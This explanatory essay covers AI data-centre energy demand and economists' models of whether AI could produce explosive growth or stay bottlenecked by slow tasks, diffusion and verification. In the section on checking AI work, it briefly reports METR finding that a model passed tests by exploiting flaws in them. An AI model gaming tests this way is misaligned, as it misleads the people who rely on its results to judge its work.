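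In November the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised the agency's forecast of data centre electricity use in 2030 to 1,000 TWh, from 950 TWh in April. Data centre use would grow by roughly 100 TWh a year, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the growth. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year over the same period. Data centres could therefore take about a tenth of the world's new renewable electricity, if all of them could use it.

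Data centres cluster in a few places. Those planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, Asianet Newsable reports, although developers will not build all of them. The IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites that have about 17 GW of capacity and could draw about 50 GW once finished. According to Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026), natural gas could supply about 60 percent of the electricity for US data centres by 2030, coal about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables around 70 percent in Europe.

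Energy use per AI task has dropped by at least a factor of ten a year. The IEA calculates that if a simple AI text query replaced every conventional internet search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video, reasoning through hard problems and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and people are moving to these uses so fast that total consumption keeps growing.

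### What happens to electricity bills

The IEA has so far found no consistent link between more data centres and higher electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. A made-up example shows how data centres can push prices either way. Suppose a regional electricity system costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 TWh, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose also that a new data centre buys another 2 TWh, and that the fuel to generate this extra electricity costs nothing.

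Enough spare capacity: $1.0 billion ÷ 12 TWh ≈ 8.3 cents

$400 million a year for new plants and lines: $1.4 billion ÷ 12 TWh ≈ 11.7 cents

In the first case everyone's price falls, because one more customer helps to pay for existing plants and lines. In the second it rises, unless regulators make the data centre pay the extra $400 million itself. The IEA recommends charges that share such costs fairly, and faster connections for data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. The risk to other customers is greatest when a company asks for far more capacity than it uses, because they may then have to pay for the idle equipment.

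### Does AI relieve energy scarcity or add to it?

The savings that companies have measured are small. In 2016 Google DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at one of Google's data centres by up to 40 percent. In 2025 it said that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes algorithms, had freed up 0.7 percent of the computing power in Google's data centres worldwide. Both figures come from the company that sells the technology. AI has also made weather forecasts more accurate, which helps grid operators predict how much wind and solar power they will have.

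The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035 if obstacles to their use disappeared, equal to 3 percent of the energy that the world's consumers use. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than three times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. But the savings depend on removing those obstacles, while the data-centre figure is a forecast. Energy companies say that a shortage of digital skills is the main obstacle, and only 10 percent of the world's electricity use falls under policies that make electricity data openly available. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and the slower reform of the systems around it.

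Economic growth could also cancel out the savings. The IEA estimates that if AI makes the economy larger, energy demand in 2035 will be 1 to 4 percent higher than it would otherwise be. An accelerationist can fairly answer that people who use more energy because they are richer do not face scarcity. The important question is whether supply grows quickly enough to keep energy cheap.

Data-centre developers are paying for new kinds of power supply, including the largest battery project yet by energy capacity, and their orders could bring down costs for later buyers. Judging by share prices, investors seem to expect AI to benefit certain suppliers, such as makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment and some nuclear companies, but not the energy industry as a whole, which is too large for AI to make much difference.

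In 2026, AI adds to energy scarcity more than it relieves it. The effect is small worldwide but serious where data centres are built faster than power lines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, so data centres now compete for turbines with everyone else building gas plants. The balance could change in the 2030s if power companies adopt existing AI tools. Fusion is unlikely to matter much by then, because even a design that AI perfected tomorrow would still need a prototype, a factory and a grid connection.

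## How could AI make the whole economy grow many times faster?

Power stations, laboratories and factories take years to build partly because people have to build them. Economists who take explosive growth seriously argue that growth today is limited by the scarcity of workers, and that machines able to do every job would remove this limit because they could build more machines. If the machines could also do research, these economists argue, each generation would be better than the last.

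### Why adding machines is not enough today

Economists call machines, buildings and other equipment capital. Each year people save part of their income and invest it in new capital, while some of the old capital wears out, which is called depreciation:

growth of capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose a rich country saves 25 percent of its income, produces a third of a dollar a year for every dollar of capital, and loses 5 percent of its capital a year. Its capital then grows by about 3 percent a year:

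0.25 × ⅓ − 0.05 ≈ 0.033

This growth can't last if the number of workers stays the same. A second lorry is of little use to a haulage firm with only one driver. With the usual weights of one third for capital and two thirds for labour, doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent. Output per unit of capital falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and the formula then gives growth of about a quarter of a percent a year, because nearly all saving goes on replacing worn-out equipment.

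*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised version in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) reviews the models of how AI could change this. It starts from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. For capital and labour, most studies put it at 1 or less, and the 26 percent above is based on a value of exactly 1. Rich countries have kept growing because technology makes each worker about 2 percent more productive every year.

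### Machines that can do every job

If machines could replace workers in every job, a firm would never run out of drivers. Doubling the machines would double output, so output per unit of capital would stay constant and the economy would grow as fast as its capital. That alone would not be dramatic. At a ratio of one third, growth would still be about 3 percent. At a ratio of 1 it would be 20 percent:

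0.25 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.20

The ratio measures how quickly machines produce output equal to their own value. A robot that costs $60,000 and adds $20,000 of output a year, after paying for materials and energy, has a ratio of one third. To reach 1, its price would have to fall to $20,000, or it would have to produce three times as much by working longer hours or faster. The same would have to happen to the mines, power stations and factory buildings that robots need, because the ratio covers all capital. The machines would also have to last, because if 20 percent of them wore out each year instead of 5, growth at a ratio of 1 would be only 5 percent.

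Land and natural resources can't multiply at all. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off, since owners of natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight reaches the ground. In their model, long-run growth depends on how fast technology improves and on the share of production that capital accounts for. If technology improves by 1 percent a year:

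Capital's share is 33 percent, as today: 1% ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 1.5%

Capital's share is 95 percent: 1% ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20%

However, with the same saving and depreciation as before, an automated economy that starts at a ratio of one third would take about 80 years to reach 10 percent growth, because its machines improve so slowly. Explosive growth within a few decades requires either machines that are far more productive from the start or much faster technological progress.

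### How cheap would an AI worker have to be?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI workers could be very productive from the start, even if technology stood still. They assume AI that does the same work as an average American worker and calculate the most it could cost for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year:

highest cost per AI worker = $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

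At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on the price of computing and a best guess that a human brain does 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Western countries have often saved 20 percent of their income, and Japan, China and Singapore have saved much more.

The result depends on AI software being as efficient as the brain, which nobody has shown for most jobs. In the model, growth falls to about 6 percent if an AI worker costs ten times as much. The $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, so a robot body for an AI plumber would cost extra.

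The model also makes a strong assumption about equipment. By its figures for the US economy, the average worker has about $424,000 of capital to work with. If investors divided their money to maximise growth, each AI worker would have about $6,400, yet the model assumes an AI worker would still produce more than a quarter of what a person produces now. That might be true of a programmer, but hardly of a builder or a machine operator. If AI workers needed as much equipment as people do, the economy would grow by only a few percent a year.

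Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They measure the 30 percent growth against the previous peak of world output, so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count as explosive. They warn against confidence in the estimate because it applies growth models to conditions economists have never observed. Besiroglu gave a higher figure, 65 percent, in his debate with Clancy, partly because the two had agreed to assume that the AI existed.

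Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages would eventually lead to full automation even without a breakthrough in AI. If engineers could build a machine that does any job at some fixed cost, however high, wages would one day exceed that cost. This argument makes explosive growth more likely eventually but has no bearing on whether it will come soon.

### Research that feeds on itself

Growth through ideas is the third step. Economists describe research with an idea production function, here in the form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

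growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 because ideas become harder to find, which is why the tenfold research boost in the previous section's example faded. With fixed effort, the right-hand side shrinks as technology improves. For steady growth, the two rates have to match like this:

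growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research effort

The ratio λ ÷ β, the return on research, is the number of times technology doubles when total research doubles. It is about one third for the US economy, based on Bloom and colleagues' data, so research effort has to grow about 3 percent a year for technology to improve 1 percent a year.

Automation changes the research effort itself. If AI does all AI research, effort equals the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Putting this into the formula gives:

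growth rate of efficiency = constant × chips^λ × (level of efficiency)^(λ − β)

If the return on research is above 1 (λ is larger than β), growth speeds up as efficiency rises, even with no new chips, and if the return is below 1, growth slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of total research takes 12 months and duplication between researchers is ignored. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − return) times as long as the one before.

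| Return on research | 1st doubling | 4th doubling | 10th doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 22 months | 78 months | Progress fades |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | Efficiency becomes infinite after about 21 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 4 months | 2 weeks | Efficiency becomes infinite after about 3½ years |

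In theory, a return slightly above 1 is enough for an explosion, but it would be slow to arrive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, for example because developers have to train and test a new model, progress can still be enormous but never becomes infinite. Ord also points out that the formula accounts for a growing number of AI researchers but not for smarter ones, which could make progress faster than the formula allows.

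### Is the return on AI research above 1?

The usual way to estimate the return is to divide the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. The results differ widely between fields. For computer chips, Trammell and Korinek calculate a return of about 5, since chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the number of people working on it, though this leaves out help from other industries. For AI software, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that progress has probably outpaced the growth of research effort. Other researchers have estimated returns of 1.89 for language models, 1.26 for image recognition and 0.83 for chess programs.

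In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a single return to research is not enough to model AI progress. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. He divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress: efficiency, which is how much work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of tasks it can do.

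AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti base a model of the whole economy on similar "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back everything else. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to be spread across them, so the total amount of research hardly grows.

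Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. He bases this on METR's time horizons and on how long METR's tasks take people, which together suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Naam reported a widening gap between test scores and performance on real work, which would lower the estimate.

The return for efficiency is the weak point, at 1.07. In Tadepalli's baseline, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grows slightly less than 2.4-fold. A small change in either figure can change the result. When he ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published range, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He says the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion. None of the fifth of simulations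 with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

Measuring research effort by staff numbers probably overstates the return. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues count as research effort. They cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the other two thirds of research effort grew at that rate, total effort would have grown about 2.9-fold a year, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would fall to about 0.85, which is below the threshold. But published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1 by the same calculation. This evidence is too weak to settle whether AI research can speed itself up without more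 chips.

The past may also be a poor guide because AI researchers would differ from human ones. Trammell and Korinek note that companies could run many copies of the best researcher, whereas human research has had to draw on less able people as it expanded. Allowing for this raises the economy-wide return from about 0.33 to 0.6. A large AI system might also combine more ideas at once than any person can. But some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and researchers might need information that only ordinary economic activity produces, such as what workers learn on the job.

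### Why better AI research might not spread

AI could speed up its own research in a self-accelerating loop that remains confined to that field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become superb at optimising code and still improve slowly at work that needs real-world data. GDP would then grow much more slowly than AI's test scores.

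They also expect growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up and then stalls. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can speed up only one of them, then even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since software that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed fits either a spurt or the start of a lasting acceleration.

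If AI automated research across the economy but people still had to do the production, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would probably not explode. With a return of one third, each round of better technology would fund too little new research. In their formula, if the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run technological growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. A large temporary boom is still possible. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and this capacity has doubled about every ten months. The boom might last long enough for researchers to develop machines that can automate production too.

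Low profits could also limit research. Firms fund research because they expect to profit from an invention before a better one replaces it. If inventions came much faster, each would earn money for less time, so firms would have less reason to invest even if AI made research cheap. Governments and AI companies with aims other than profit might still pay for it.

### Feedback through the whole economy

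*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models networks of research fields. Its main idea is that feedback loops too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and chip research by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. Neither field can keep accelerating alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent, and progress accelerates. For any number of fields, the condition for acceleration is that the combined feedback exceeds 1 after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

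Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra income pays for more research and equipment. In their simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of work in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that still need people don't prevent this if AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough.

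The assumptions that matter most are therefore how quickly AI takes over tasks and how far an advance in one field helps another. Tadepalli's capability estimate supports fast automation in software, where AI is strongest. There is much less evidence for laboratories and factories, and a simulation that fits AI's best-measured years may reveal little about them. Three of the four researchers are also involved in other work that forecasts rapid change. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on Halperin and Houlden's mathematics, puts the chance of sustaining an acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, about 65 percent for improvements in chip technology, and 80 percent for the production of more chips. Korinek co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) for Anthropic's research institute.

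The economic loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building chip factories and power plants. It is already running within individual AI companies, which earn more as their models improve and spend the money on chips to train better ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. It can't grow at that rate for long unless AI makes the whole economy much larger.

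Explosive growth becomes much easier to achieve if both production and research are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu add the return on research, about 0.32, to the return on capital. If doubling the machines doubles output, the return on capital is 1 and the total is 1.32. Doubling investment in both machines and research would then multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The extra output would pay for a still larger round of investment, so growth would keep accelerating. This works as long as the total is above 1, which requires a return on capital above 0.68, so even fairly strong limits from land or materials would not prevent it. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that machines can do essentially everything, including physical work.

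The closest historical parallel is population growth. For most of history, larger populations had more ideas, which increased food production and allowed populations to grow further. The economist Michael Kremer found that, over a very long period, the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in proportion to the population's size. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it because their numbers would again rise with income. The parallel is better evidence that this feedback can accelerate growth than that it would do so quickly, since the historical acceleration took thousands of years and estimates of early growth are uncertain.

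### Would there be any warning?

If automated production came first, economic statistics should show it. Investment in computers and robots would rise sharply as a share of the economy, and capital would start to replace labour broadly. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in 2021 and found almost none. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 lead to the same conclusion, and that the supply chains for robots and computers show little sign of a self-reinforcing boom.

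If automated AI research came first, the usual statistics might show little until shortly before growth took off, because the early gains would happen inside a few companies. Steady GDP growth is therefore evidence against an explosion already under way in production, but only weak evidence against one starting in AI research. The growth rate of efficiency in frontier models and the share of computing power that companies use to run AI researchers would be better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share and have asked AI companies to publish both figures.

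## What could keep economic growth close to normal?

In the models that produce explosive growth, machines do almost every job. Economists who expect growth to stay near 2 percent, or to rise to perhaps 5 percent, think that people will keep doing an important share of the work for decades, and that this share will limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu set out the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI makes cheaper by the average saving on that work. About a fifth of US work tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that it could take them over or speed them up, and firms could profitably automate only about a quarter of those soon, as Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* summarises. That leaves about 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the saving, Acemoglu used experiments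 in which writers and customer-service agents worked with AI. Their labour costs fell by about 27 percent, and labour makes up a little over half the cost of such work, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 percent:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

TFP would therefore be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.55 percent because he also assumes smaller savings on harder tasks, such as those without a clear right answer.

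This method works well for small changes, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling each of the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving multiplies the result by eight, to 5.3 percent over the decade, close to Cowen's half a point a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Goldman Sachs projected about 1.5 points a year for a decade.

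Acemoglu assumed that AI would make existing tasks cheaper and do little else. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he took only one sentence to dismiss large effects on science within ten years, although faster research could raise growth more than any saving on today's tasks. Cowen, whose own forecast is modest, similarly thinks that Acemoglu's gains look small because he assumes AI won't do anything new, according to Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*.

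The experiments Acemoglu used measured people working with the chatbots of 2023. The models of late 2026 can finish whole software projects and about two-fifths of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index, so the share of tasks exposed to AI and the cost saving on those tasks should be higher now. The share that firms can profitably automate is less certain, because it also depends on how quickly they reorganise, and more than two years of Acemoglu's ten-year forecast have already passed.

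A month after repeating the 0.55 percent figure in June 2026, Acemoglu signed the Stanford statement along with more than 200 other economists and technology leaders, including 15 Nobel laureates. It warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and within a decade instead of a century, according to Vesti.bg's *Икономисти срещу AI*. He could have signed while thinking that outcome unlikely, but his signature is hard to reconcile with an estimate that leaves it out altogether. In October he posted questions about AI, which Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu granted that current models have impressive capabilities, but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence.

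### How a few slow tasks can hold back the rest

Multiplying shares by savings stops working when the savings become very large. Suppose half the staff of a restaurant cook and half serve. If a machine does all the cooking for free, the cooks can become waiters and the restaurant can serve twice as many meals. It can't serve ten times as many, because someone still has to carry each meal to the table, which makes serving the bottleneck.

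Most businesses are more flexible than this restaurant, because they can partly make up for a scarce task with more of a plentiful one. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1 and AI makes a share s of them free and unlimited. Output per worker can then rise at most by this factor:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With half the tasks free and σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 0.5⁻² = 4. It doubles once because the free tasks partly make up for the scarce ones, and again because the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With σ = 0, as in the restaurant, only the second doubling happens.

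| Share of tasks that become free | Maximum output, σ = 0.3 | Maximum output, σ = 0.5 | Yearly growth if the σ = 0.5 maximum takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 15% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 10 times | 25 times | 38% | 11% |
| 95% | 72 times | 400 times | 82% | 22% |

Counting only the gain from AI, automating half of all tasks would bring double-digit growth if it took ten years, but less than 5 percent a year if it took thirty. Even in the faster case, growth would then fall back unless AI automated more tasks. The last tasks to be automated also add the most to output. At σ = 0.5, going from 90 to 95 percent of tasks automated quadruples output, the same multiple as automating the first 50 percent.

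These are upper limits, since AI costs money to run and displaced workers may not move into the remaining jobs. Jones gives a much lower figure in an illustration where AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent in total, according to Conversable Economist. The same kind of calculation gives 19 percent if σ is about 0.2 and none of the displaced workers does other work. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by about 140 percent. A low σ is therefore not enough to make the gain small, because the gain also depends on whether accountants can become nurses or builders, and how long that takes.

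AI can add little to GDP if it benefits only one industry. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, according to a passage from Jones and Tonetti in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*. This estimate excludes the work that software could automate in other industries, which is the main reason people care about AI that writes code.

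### Why services that resist automation get more expensive

The economist William Baumol described a related effect in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did when the music was written, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other work. Services that are hard to automate therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and people spend a growing share of their income on them.

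Suppose people start by spending half their income on digital products and half on personal care, with σ = 0.5. Productivity in digital products doubles every year, while productivity in care doesn't change. The economy grows by 37 percent in the first year, 13 percent in the fifth and 2.5 percent in the tenth. It never exceeds four times its original size, the same limit as before. By the tenth year digital products account for only 3 percent of spending, because they have become so cheap. According to a comment on a 2021 growth report, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, the faster one product improves, the sooner overall growth falls to the rate at which the other improves.

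Something like this has already happened to computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income going to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The share fell because prices fell faster than use grew.

An Oxford researcher uses this kind of reasoning in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) to conclude that an AI boom is an illusion. He argues that child and elderly care, construction and hospitality will gain little, and that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise output by only 20 percent, because they make up about 20 percent of the British and American economies. But if that gain came within a decade, it would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the US rate.

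### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links uses σ = 0.3 and seven decades of US data. No official statistics record which tasks firms have automated, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool for estimates, a step they call "heroic".

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself gains almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the task level. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, business total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less by 2023.

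They then ran the model forward in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but growth explodes only once AI has automated the last weak links. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links.

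The exact dates deserve little weight. The March 2026 version included a warning that its numbers might change, and they had already changed. A Markus' Academy summary of a talk on an earlier version gives a 75-year delay before explosive growth and attributes about half of past growth to automation. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued a new version by Jones and Tonetti on 23 November.

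Accelerationists can also object to the choice of historical evidence. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* praises the paper's account of past automation but notes that nothing in the model is specific to AI, so it is unlikely to change an optimist's mind. Clancy, who argued the sceptical side against Besiroglu in 2023, partly agrees. In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he calls the economic models weak evidence because the same model can produce ordinary or infinite growth depending on its assumptions.

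By contrast, in the model from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. The researchers said they were surprised by how quickly this happened. The result is consistent with the bottleneck formula. At σ = 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks free allows output to double, and doubling within four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. Such growth would be brief unless automation continued.

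Jones now has a financial tie to one side of the debate. He has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay. He finished the essay before the company approached him, and its modest forecast does not serve an AI company's interests. Jones also co-wrote, with Korinek and others, the Anthropic paper on scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year.

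### People may not be able to check the work

If AI does more of the work, checking it may become the bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a contract. If AI drafts are free and take one hour to check, the lawyer can produce ten times as many contracts. If a careful check takes five hours, the lawyer can produce only twice as many.

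Catalini and colleagues think this explains why people first used AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. Longer projects are harder to judge, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol passed tests by exploiting flaws in them. The supply of people who can check AI's work well may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI takes over, and experts who write down what they know help train their replacements. Using one AI system to check another helps less than it seems, because both may miss the same errors.

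Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI work before all of it has been checked, because the firms keep the profit while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output could then grow explosively while the economy produces much less of what people want. In that case, a shortage of checkers would make GDP a worse measure of progress without necessarily keeping GDP growth low.

People don't have to check everything themselves, as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. Few kinds of work can be checked as strictly as Lean checks proofs, but firms may also stop checking once AI makes fewer mistakes than their staff, much as people rarely recheck a calculator's results.

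### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but spread gradually. Jones borrows their phrase for the slower of his two scenarios.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI models from the development of useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through firms and daily life. Each step has its own speed limit. When factory owners first adopted electricity, many just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around small motors on individual machines and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect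 AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as has happened with self-driving cars, because users need evidence of reliability that only careful real-world use can provide. They also expect more and more people to work supervising AI.

Slow diffusion would spread the same gain over more years, so the thirty-year column in the table looks almost ordinary. Growth after that depends on the kind of invention. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo led to further inventions across the economy and the microscope improved research, so their effects on growth lasted longer.

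AI may spread faster than electricity did, because offices can use it on computers they already own, whereas factories needed new wiring, machines and buildings. New firms can also organise around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that haven't adapted. This argument is stronger for software and office services than for hospitals or construction, where licences, liability and physical work slow new firms too.

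### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago think AI's abilities are exploding but that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), which gives their personal views, they suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. Imas is also Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), so he is arguing against a prediction that would make his employer's products look better.

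They advise readers to think first about how rich a country will be and only then about its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They suspect that starting from the final level of wealth would lead most people to guess much lower growth rates.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace workers, but they argue that this would happen in practice only if five assumptions all hold.

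| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly across the whole economy | Firms adopt it slowly, or robots lag behind software |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Spending shifts to messy jobs that are hard to automate, services people want from another person, or scarce physical inputs such as land |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Displaced workers buy less, so firms see less reason to expand |
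| AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value | Attackers disable a system on which many businesses depend |
| AI automates research, so technology improves explosively | Experiments and trials still take time, or ideas become harder to find |

The third assumption matters because the models that produce fast growth often produce very low wages. In a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). The owners of the machines would then have to do most of the spending and investing. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that if weak links slow growth, a cyberattack that damages a single one can do a lot of harm.

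The five conditions for much faster growth are not independent, since AI good enough to automate the whole economy would probably also be good at research and at defending computers. Treating them as independent can make that growth look less likely than it is. If each had a 70 percent chance, for example, multiplying them would give only a 17 percent chance of all five. The fifth condition may not be necessary, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap AI workers are enough for growth of 30 percent a year without any improvement in technology.

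Moll and Imas also suggest why people in AI companies expect rapid growth. Engineers see their own work changing very fast and may assume the rest of the economy resembles it. Some people may have a motive to believe in rapid growth, and others may be swayed by the appeal of growth theory's mathematics.

### Could AI workers remove the obstacles?

Besiroglu and others who expect explosive growth see AI more as a huge new workforce than as a tool that firms must learn to use. These workers could remove bottlenecks themselves by reorganising firms, designing better robots, handling paperwork and checking each other's results. Removing each remaining bottleneck would also become more valuable, because the tasks before and after it would cost almost nothing.

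Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation, or a preference for human-made goods and services, could keep large parts of the economy from being automated. They still find the bottleneck argument relatively weak, because automating the rest would bring a huge one-time gain. The formula supports them if automation is fast and goes far enough. Making 80 percent of tasks free at σ = 0.5 would let output grow 25-fold. If that took 20 years, growth would average about 17 percent a year until the gain ran out.

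In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu also argued that accelerations are normal over the long run. They discuss how farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherer societies, and industrial societies faster than both. Those economies also had weak links, but their growth still sped up, though over far longer than ten years.

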